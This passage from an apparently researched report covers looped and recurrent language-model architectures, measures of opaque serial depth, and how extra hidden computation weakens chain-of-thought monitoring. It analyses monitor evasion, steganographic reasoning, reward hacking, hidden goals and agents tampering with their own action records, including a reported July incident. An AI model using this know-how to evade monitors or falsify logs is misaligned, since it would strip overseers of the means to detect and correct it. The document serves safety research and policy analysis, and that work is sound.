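If the report is right, OpenAI's use of the technique is stronger evidence than any of those experiments, because OpenAI can test designs at a scale that academic groups can't afford. Rivals still can't tell from Astra's scores how much the technique helped, since OpenAI also changed its training data and its reinforcement learning. They would have to run their own comparisons, and methods that add loops to an already trained model would let them run a first test with little compute.

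A developer that can no longer monitor its models' reasoning bears some of the resulting harm itself, whereas in a simple race the winner passes the harm on to everyone else. A company whose own agents have broken out of a test has good reason to want to know what its next agents are thinking. That reason is weaker for a company that has had no such incident or that believes a competitor will go ahead anyway.

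### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and open-weight developers

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind publishes enough about its frontier models for outsiders to tell whether the models loop any layers. At Google DeepMind, Mozer and colleagues argue for recurrence across tokens, while Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah developed opaque serial depth, a measure of how much computation a model can do without readable text. The published argument for recurrence doesn't mean that Gemini uses it, but the company has people who could build such a model and people who would object.

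Developers who release their models' weights have different incentives, because many of their users run models on their own hardware, where storing fewer weights helps most. The larger KV cache reduces the memory saved. Huginn and Ouro are both open models, so other developers have working code to start from.

An open release would make looping easy to detect, because the software that runs the model has to contain the loop. Anyone could count the layer applications and check for a shared cache, which nobody can do for Astra. But once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor how people use the model. Reading the chain of thought is then up to users, and many of them have no reason to do it.

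### Public commitments

In July 2025, 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the nearest thing the industry has to a joint position. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were among the signatories. The paper describes the ability to read a model's reasoning as a safety opportunity that may be fragile, and recommends that frontier developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability".

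The text recommends considering the effect but sets no limit on it, so OpenAI could have weighed the loss, limited the number of loops and gone ahead, as its researchers say it did, and still have followed the recommendation. Adler's red line was therefore an understanding among researchers, not a written promise, which helps explain why the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI crossed it.

OpenAI went further in the Astra card, writing that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't give the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close its models are to it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about 11 weeks later, scored higher at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI may have judged that this stayed within its limit, or that other evidence made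 up for it. Mowshowitz concluded that the company doesn't seem to have any plan to fix the problem.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) called for more than voluntary restraint, asking for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Coordination would address the precedent problem because a shared limit removes the advantage of being the first to exceed it.

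### Earlier forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American company gives its models "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027, which lets them pass hidden states from step to step instead of relying on text. The forecasters thought the gains were not worth the loss of training efficiency in 2025 but would be by 2027. They acknowledged that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English.

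Astra arrived half a year before that date with a weaker design. If the reports are accurate, its recurrence is capped and happens within a token, while *AI 2027* describes recurrence across tokens. If The Information's source is right, the forecast was correct that a leading company would give up some transparency for performance. Recurrence across tokens still depends on solving the training problem.

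Another LessWrong essay, *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects chain-of-thought monitoring never to be easier than it is now, and predicts that within a year it will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI currently gives it. This prediction doesn't depend on recurrence. It is one observer's judgement, but OpenAI's own warning about future generations of models points the same way. If both are right, monitoring could lose much of its value while models still reason mainly in text, before any company has made recurrence across tokens work at scale.

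## Measuring how much a model can compute without writing

Pachocki answered OpenAI's critics by citing a ratio of depths, but AI companies have no agreed way of measuring depth. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one in March 2026, and Redwood Research published a more specific version later that year. Both measure the depth an architecture allows. A trained model may use only part of that depth, so other researchers test what models can solve when they have to answer immediately.

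### The longest path through a circuit

Counting layers works for ordinary transformers, but a layer has no fixed definition. An attention step involves more sequential work than a matrix multiplication, and a new design may not have layers in the usual sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe a network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that carry numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

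They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
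- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding more neurons to a layer barely changes the depth, because the neurons all work at the same time and adding up n numbers in pairs takes only log₂ n steps. Depth therefore distinguishes sequential work from parallel work, which matters for a problem like repeated squaring.

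Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the number of gates to a polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, a table with the answer to every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth, and researchers report these bounds.

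Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure hidden computation by joining all the forward passes of a conversation into one circuit and marking some points in it, usually the tokens, as readable. Opaque serial depth is the longest path between two readable points that passes through no other readable point. Their algorithm starts at a readable point and works backwards through the operations that feed into it, adding up their depths along the longest branch and stopping wherever it reaches another readable point.

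The table gives the results for Google's open Gemma 3 models, calculated by hand and by a program that the researchers released.

| Model | By hand | By program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes seconds, while a person may need hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses shortcuts. For instance, it may add a constant to a finished sum in a separate step instead of including it in the sum. The length of the text has little effect on the bound. For the largest model, the bound calculated by hand is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T for T tokens, so a text of 131,072 tokens adds only 340.

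Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 11 billion weights per token. Its opaque depth was 4,096, well under half that of Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque depth than ordinary ones. The comparison is rough, because their model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, a difference that accounts for about two-fifths of the gap.

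### What counts as readable

The choice of which points count as readable can change a model's opaque depth far more than any detail of the circuit. For example, a Coconut model that takes 1,000 hidden steps has the opaque depth of a single forward pass if someone can read each step, and 1,000 times that depth if nobody can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether a reader who sees only the marked point can answer questions about the model's reasoning, including questions chosen to make the reader fail. The second is to look at what training rewarded at that point. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably means roughly what a person would take it to mean, though this argument weakens as other training pressures grow. The researchers acknowledge that both methods require judgement.

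Sheffield and colleagues replace that judgement with a fixed rule in their version, NLS depth. A model's output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with assigned meanings, such as the one that ends a text.
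- The developer hasn't turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data.

The last condition rules out a workaround in which a developer trains a model to convert its hidden states into English-looking text after each forward pass and back into hidden states before the next. The text would look readable but would carry the hidden states between passes.

Sheffield and colleagues also rule out sending the gradient back through the tokens in training. In an ordinary model, the gradient stops at the sampled token. If it could pass through, training would adjust earlier outputs in whatever direction helped later passes, and nothing would preserve the outputs' human meaning. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write whole answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the search stays mostly among texts that draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

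NLS depth therefore doesn't change under ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way so that developers can calculate the score before training starts. A rule that required clean English would also tempt developers to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it less honest.

The drawback is that the two definitions can give very different depths for the same model. Suppose reinforcement learning leaves a model writing 10,000 tokens of apparent gibberish that it uses to reason. Its NLS depth is still that of one forward pass. Under the question test of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the tokens would not count as readable, so the depth would be up to 10,000 times as large. A low NLS depth means that the reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as human language, but people may no longer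 be able to understand those tokens.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output, leaves a similar gap. A model with low depth could gain skills it wouldn't have developed on its own by learning from a deeper one, and its score would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they train on the output of models with high NLS depth.

### Calculating the score of one forward pass

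Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state and S the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the number of layers doubles this. Doubling the length of the hidden state adds 400, and doubling the text adds 100.

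The detailed example is Gemma 3 1B, in which 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens.

| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 10 |
| Compare queries with keys | 9 |
| Turn the matches into weights | 2 |
| Add up the weighted values of 512 tokens | 11 |
| Combine the results into one update | 10 |
| Normalise the update and add it to the hidden state | 3 |
| Feed-forward part | 28 |
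| Total | 73 |

The other four layers read the whole text of up to 32,768 tokens. Adding up 64 times as many values takes six more steps, so these layers have a depth of 79. Choosing the output token takes 32 steps. The bound for the model is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954, and the formula gives almost the same figure, 1,976.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model. The figures differ because the methods count operations differently. Redwood's gates can do several small operations at once, and two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value. Depths from different methods are therefore not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, measuring both with the same method. Pachocki's ratio to GPT-4 doesn't meet that standard.

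### How the designs score

NLS depth applies to a whole AI system, including its memory and any other agents it works with. If everything passes through ordinary text, a conversation of any length has the depth of a single forward pass at the maximum text length. This holds even when many agents exchange written messages or store written notes. The table gives the scores of several designs as multiples of one ordinary forward pass.

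| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a written chain of thought | 1 |
| Text diffusion model that passes on only tokens between steps | about 1 |
| Whole stack run twice per token, with a separate cache for each loop | 2 |
| Abstract chain of thought with 128 tokens | 128 |
| Coconut with 1,000 hidden steps | 1,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer after 1,000 tokens | 1,000 |
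| Hidden states saved as memory and reused in later conversations | grows as the model reads and rewrites the memory |

The full-bandwidth transformer gets the same score as Coconut because the tokens it writes don't shorten its hidden path. The abstract chain fails the condition on new vocabulary. Sheffield and colleagues considered a simpler rule that would count any output of a few bits as readable, but it would give the abstract chain the same score as English.

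Some recurrent models, such as the Mamba family, have only moderately more depth than a transformer. They pass a hidden state along the text, but software can compute the same result in parallel by combining steps in pairs. The definition uses the shallowest circuit, so it counts the depth of this parallel version.

The measure is less useful for text diffusion models, which revise many tokens at once. Sheffield and colleagues expect the models' intermediate drafts to be harder to follow than a chain of thought, although the depth is as low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note a related limitation of all such scores, which is that a readable token is a snapshot of the calculation, and a series of snapshots may not explain how the model got from one to the next.

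NLS depth also doesn't capture one change that worries Sheffield and colleagues. If models that already have deep hidden recurrence start exchanging hidden states instead of text, the longest path may hardly grow, but far more computation is hidden. The researchers propose also tracking the total arithmetic that a group of models can do without producing readable text along the way.

### Slow growth in ordinary models

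Across open-weight models, NLS depth is closely correlated with the number of layers, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

Depth grows slowly because developers use most of the extra computation for wider layers. Depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so doubling the depth goes with about 16 times as many weights. If developers also follow the usual advice to increase weights in proportion to the square root of training computation, depth rises as the eighth root of that computation. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. A model that loops through its layers twice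 can achieve the same doubling in one release.

Two open Chinese models stand out for their high depth scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run repeats a small calculation many times and adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But the procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't carry out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues describe its effect on the score as a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi-K3's high score more seriously, because that model's attention carries a hidden state along the text.

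Because of such cases, NLS depth is much better at identifying large changes than small ones. A developer could explain away a factor of two as an artefact of the counting rules, but not a factor of 1,000. The measure is therefore least reliable for a model that repeats some layers once or twice, as Astra probably does.

### What models solve without writing

A model's depth limits how much sequential work it can do without writing, but the model may not have learned to use all of that depth. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors, many of them linked to Redwood, measured performance directly. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools and safety topics such as hiding messages in text. They used prompts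 and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

They estimated how hard each question was in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. The second was the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used in any correct answer across eight attempts.

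They then calculated a time horizon with the method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR. The method fits a curve to a model's success rate p on tasks that take a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of three minutes and k = 1, a model would solve two-thirds of the tasks that take a person 90 seconds and a third of those that take six minutes.

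GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days in human time (95% confidence interval 167 to 691) and every 437 days in tokens (341 to 571). The trend held when the researchers dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times. If the trend continues, models will be able to do about 7 minutes of human work without writing by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030.

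Progress is about twice as fast when models can write out their reasoning as when they can't. METR's paper gives a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks, and Ward and colleagues estimate 182 days. Ward and colleagues also find that the trends with and without written reasoning diverge after GPT-4, because most of the gains since then have come from writing out reasoning.

Three minutes of work is enough for some decisions, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but Ward and colleagues don't think it is enough to plan a long deception. Still, they regard the figure as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in text aren't used to answering immediately, and better prompting might raise their scores. A model could also hide some reasoning inside an innocent-looking answer. On the other hand, some of the questions test memory, and a model that recalls an answer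 hasn't done three minutes of reasoning.

The series ends with GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest a roughly tenfold increase for Astra. A tenfold increase from three minutes would be half an hour, which is more than the trend projects for 2030. This is only a rough estimate, because the institute may have used different tasks and a different starting point. But at the trend's rate, a tenfold increase would take more than three years, and GPT-5.5 and Astra both date from 2026.

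### OpenAI's study of the causes

An OpenAI study of 10 November 2026, which Pachocki co-wrote, looked for the causes of such changes. It examined how four parts of a model's development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which it used as proxies for monitorability. The Russian edition of Inc. magazine reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Part of development | What the researchers found |
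|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity goes with better no-CoT reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can increase controllability |

The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more capable. Their summary lists both architecture and lower perplexity as factors without ranking them or specifying the architectural changes, so it doesn't show how much loops contributed to Astra's ability to compute without writing.

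Other OpenAI data suggest that pretraining could account for a lot. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the average loss of OpenAI's models on text kept out of training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3.

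The steep improvement came in the same year as the reports of recurrent depth, which makes the two causes hard for outsiders to separate. They may also overlap, because extra loops improve next-token prediction and part of their effect would appear as lower perplexity. The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons with older models, and it acknowledges using little held-out text.

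The finding about reinforcement learning reverses one from March, when OpenAI introduced its controllability test. The study behind the test found that reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Astra's shorter chains could explain only part of the later rise, because Astra also scored far higher than its predecessors on chains of equal length.

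A model's control over its chain of thought also doesn't reliably predict how well it can evade monitors. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of the November tests.

### How well depth predicts unwritten ability

In ordinary transformers, depth is a weak predictor of what a model can do without writing. At the rates in the two Redwood papers, depth doubles in about three and a half years, and over that time the no-CoT horizon grows about tenfold. Even at the slow end of the confidence interval, the horizon would grow about three and a half times. The comparison is loose because the depth figures come from open models, while the horizon comes from a series that starts with GPT-2 and ends with closed frontier models. But the gap is too large for depth to track unwritten ability closely.

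One reason is that a model can learn to use its layers better. If better training halved the five layers that the 100-layer model needs for each squaring, the model could do forty squarings per forward pass instead of twenty, the same gain as doubling its depth. Sheffield and colleagues describe a similar case in which a developer trains a model to carry out several steps of its chain of thought in a single pass. The model can then do more without writing, but its NLS depth stays the same.

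Many tasks also need few sequential steps. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered questions on which o3-mini wrote about 1,500 tokens, yet GPT-5.5 probably has only around a hundred layers. If each of those tokens had been a step that depended on the previous one, GPT-5.5 would have needed to complete some 15 steps per layer. More likely, o3-mini's reasoning included a lot of wording, checks and separate calculations that a model can do in parallel, or GPT-5.5 had more stored knowledge than o3-mini.

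Depth matters much more when the steps depend on each other. For example, looping helped a great deal on the nested arithmetic test by Ouro's developers. Long sequential plans resemble that test more than a quiz does, so a benchmark average could understate how much looping helps with them.

Astra's longer no-CoT horizon seems to have more than one cause. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. If the horizon grew in proportion to depth, it would have doubled or tripled, but the UK institute's tests suggest a tenfold increase. The rest would have to come from better pretraining, other changes, or a horizon that grows faster than depth. OpenAI could find out by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing their no-CoT horizons.

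## Safety arguments that rest on the depth limit

Two safety arguments rely on the limit on how much a model can compute without writing. The argument for monitoring is that a model can't work out a dangerous plan in a single forward pass, so it has to write part of it down, where people can catch it. The argument about learned search is that a network with few sequential steps can't run a long hidden search for ways to reach a goal. More depth weakens both arguments, and changes in how models write can weaken them even if the depth stays the same.

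### Why a dangerous plan should show up in text

Korbak and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument for monitoring in their 2025 position paper. They describe the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory, where it keeps intermediate results for later steps. A model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, even when it doesn't need to, which they call propensity. It may also do so because it can't do the task otherwise, which they call necessity, and only this second reason depends on the depth limit.

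The argument from necessity has four premises:

- Difficulty: a seriously harmful plan needs more steps in sequence than the model can take without writing.
- Bottleneck: the remaining steps have to pass through written text.
- Legibility: the text means what a reader would take it to mean.
- Oversight: someone reads the text in time and acts on it.

The architecture of an ordinary transformer guarantees the bottleneck, but the argument's other premises could be false. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They think it is likely needed for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer. But an AI system with permission to move money needs very little reasoning to send it to the wrong account, and people are trusting such systems with more and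 more high-stakes tasks.

Korbak and colleagues are more confident about legibility, because models learn to write from human text. Oversight is mainly a practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that thousands of AI agents can write millions of pages, so developers have to leave most of the reading to other AI models, which make mistakes.

Monitoring has already exposed misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, or obeyed instructions planted on a website, often said so in their chains of thought, in words such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much models write such things because they need to and how much because they tend to. A model probably doesn't need to write "Let's hack" before a simple trick. These cases are good evidence that reading chains of thought is useful today, but weak evidence that models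 couldn't carry out such plans without writing them down.

### How depth changes what a model has to write

In the 100-layer example, each step of a calculation takes five layers, so the model can take 20 steps between written results. For a plan with 60 steps, each depending on the one before, the model must write at least two intermediate results, after steps 20 and 40. The table gives the same count for the other designs.

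| Design | Steps possible without writing | Results it must write for a 60-step plan | Results it must write for a 1,000-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 layers | 20 | 2 | 49 |
| Larger fixed depth, 200 layers | 40 | 1 | 24 |
| Variable depth, up to 400 layers | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| Final hidden state enters the next token, over 1,000 tokens | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the depth halves the written evidence of a long plan and removes it for plans of 21 to 40 steps. The argument for monitoring still holds for longer plans, but monitors have less text to examine. The results that do appear may also reveal little, since one might be only a time of day. Korbak and colleagues stress that the bottleneck guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and that this part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

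Nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and the proposed thresholds differ widely. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, compares two of them. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, would still describe a model as relying mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 consecutive operations bypasses readable words. By his count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 consecutive operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and stay within his limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has asked experts on circuits about such arguments. They told him that a depth limit helps only if it is very low, and he dismisses a limit in the hundreds as "a fake bound". The post assumes that he means hundreds of layers, in which case ordinary frontier models are already close to the range he distrusts.

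Counting steps also doesn't capture how sensitive the difficulty premise is to depth. According to the same post, tests of no-CoT capability suggest that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate comes from open models that differ in more than their depth, and the post says repeated layers will probably help less than new ones. But a test of serial arithmetic in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* also suggests that the length of task a model can handle grows faster than its depth. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra managed chains of calculations about seven times as long as GPT-4 did, although Pachocki put its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Better training may explain part of that gap.

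Joey Yudelson made a more reassuring estimate for SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. By this estimate, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitor. This is also a rough extrapolation from no-CoT results.

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that the threshold may be lower than researchers had assumed. OpenAI's agents showed a strong interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. A model that can falsify its record needs only enough unwritten computation to find a way around the monitor. It can then do the rest of its thinking unobserved, instead of having to plan everything in one forward pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* judges that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to find a reliable method of this kind, but that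 ten or twenty times might be.

If depth varies, a safety argument has to assume the highest number of loops the model can run, since the model could use extra loops on the tokens where it plans something harmful. The current setting may also understate what the model could do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now and could easily turn up. Turning it up would achieve little in most published looped models. The worry is more serious if a developer trained a model with many loops and released it with few, or if a little extra training would make more loops useful.

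With recurrence across tokens, the difficulty premise fails for nearly any plan, because the hidden path lengthens with the text. Monitoring then relies only on the model's propensity to write down its reasoning. A full-bandwidth transformer still writes at every step, so a monitor might catch one that happens to write down what it intends. But Korbak and colleagues don't consider monitoring robust when it relies on propensity, since future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning. A developer could restore the difficulty premise by capping the number of hidden steps.

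### When the text itself changes

A model of any depth can produce written reasoning that people can't follow. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results whether or not a person can follow the reasoning, so more of this training may push a model's reasoning away from ordinary English. Some developers also train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or to keep offensive content out, which may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

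Korbak and colleagues also describe indirect pressure on the chain of thought. The same weights produce the chain and the final answer, so training the answer to please people can change the chain too. Even fixing problems that a monitor has found could change it. If developers repeatedly use chains of thought to find and close loopholes in their training tasks, the remaining loopholes may be the ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

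In all these cases, the depth limit still forces a long calculation through the text, but the reader may no longer understand that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss experiments that changed models' prompts to try to get them past a monitor, on tasks the models could do only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to hide what they were doing, which is the most direct support for the argument from necessity. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training would teach a model to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which transformers can do in principle. After such training, a developer could still conclude that the model hadn't worked out a long plan within one forward pass, but not that a harmless-looking chain of thought was harmless.

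### Search inside a forward pass

The worry about learned search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper describes a network, called a mesa-optimiser, that learns to search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside the network. Training selects for good results on the training tasks, so the network's goal may differ from the one its developers intended, and the difference may show only in new situations.

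A search often works in rounds of proposing, evaluating and improving a plan. Each round depends on the last, so a network with few sequential steps can complete only a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues support this with a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning when actions have partly random outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve such planning problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

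The 1987 result describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't determine how large a planning problem a particular 100-layer network can handle. A wide network can also search in parallel. Choosing among ten actions at each of six moves gives a million sequences. A network wide enough to score them all at once could find the best one by comparing them in pairs, which takes 20 rounds. With 20 moves there are 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to score at once, so the network would have to search step by step or rely on rules of thumb learned in training.

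The depth limit therefore restricts how far ahead a hidden search can look, but it doesn't prevent a short search or determine its goal. A network that weighs a dozen options and picks the one that best serves an unintended goal fits Hubinger and colleagues' description. It can repeat this at every token, so many short searches could produce a long plan, with the chosen actions visible in the text but not the goal behind them.

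Twice the depth allows a search about twice as long. Loops might help a search more than new layers do, because a search repeats the same operation, and Ouro's developers found that looping helped most on tasks of that kind. But Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that many loops soon stop doing anything new. They gave four looped models 256 school maths problems and measured how far each hidden state was from its value after 128 loops. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model with added loops, but kept drifting in Ouro. In a separate test, Huginn's states became more useful for answering questions over about ten loops, then stopped improving.

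A search can't continue once the state stops changing, so the models that settle probably do little hidden searching after the first ten loops or so. Future models may differ, because a developer who wanted longer hidden calculations would train the loop to keep changing the state. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts a model's reasoning.

With recurrence across tokens, the depth limit gives no protection, because the search could go on for as long as the text does, with the goal, the options and their scores passing from token to token in hidden states. Without recurrence, the limit on each forward pass remains, but if the text becomes unreadable, the model can run a long search in writing that nobody understands.

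### Reading a looped state

More hidden computation would matter less if people could read hidden states directly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests this might be possible because a looped model has to keep its state in a form that it could turn into words after any loop, which might keep its internal concepts close to human ones.

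Researchers usually test this with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if it were the final state, to see which tokens rank highest. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it on Huginn, along with a variant they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through the model's exit layers. They gave the model short sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer at once.

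The decoded tokens depended on the layer and the method. At the last layer of the repeated block, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. At the first layer of the block, the logit lens did produce digits. A monitor that used the wrong lens would therefore have shown nonsense while the model was doing a calculation.

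Lu and colleagues then looked for signs that Huginn solves arithmetic problems in stages. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that reasons step by step should find 6 before 7. They tracked the intermediate result and the final answer in 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly. Both rose together in the ranking of likely tokens during the early loops, with the final answer ahead. At around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most examples, which might mean that the model was rechecking its work. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning but don't rule it out.

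Huginn may also have done little reasoning in its hidden states for the experiment to find. When it had to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, it solved 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with up to 256. With written reasoning it solved 25% on the stricter count and 38% on the looser one. The experiment can't show whether people could read a looped model that did a lot of its reasoning in its hidden states.

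Other findings are more encouraging. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) decoded a looped model's states on one-digit sums. When the model failed, support for the right digit fluctuated or drifted from loop to loop instead of rising steadily. This pattern could help identify unreliable answers. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop tends to repeat the stages of a whole ordinary transformer, which gathers information from other tokens, builds up a representation and then refines the prediction. Methods developed for ordinary models may therefore work on looped ones, though knowing that a layer refines predictions doesn't reveal what the model is planning.

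Researchers have had more success interpreting models that pass hidden states between tokens, at least on arithmetic. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, a similar method that trains hidden reasoning to match a version of the model that reasons in text. Both methods took six hidden steps. On two logic tests, removing all the hidden steps barely changed the models' answers, so there was little point in interpreting them. The steps did matter on maths problems.

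One of these problems involves three crossword puzzles at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. Decoding the hidden steps gave 30, 40 and 70 in that order, the two partial times and the total. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that checks whether the numbers of a known solution appear in the hidden steps in a possible order. At best, it found a full solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. They also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. It produces a guess at what a hidden step contains, then tests the guess by changing the numbers in the question and checking that the hidden step changes to match. This produced a verified chain for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

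These models have about a billion weights or fewer, and they learned their hidden steps from written solutions. These steps are hardest to read when the models go wrong, which is when a monitor most needs to read them. An intention to deceive is also harder to recognise in the steps than a number such as 40.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear formula can rebuild written reasoning steps from hidden ones in models of up to eight billion weights. But a decoder can find patterns that play no part in how the model works. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns researchers had attributed to hidden recurrence also appeared in models trained in the same stages without it, and even in untrained models. A convincing test of hidden-state reading would have to include such controls and show that changing the decoded content changes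 the model's behaviour.

### Whether monitoring was ever meant to last

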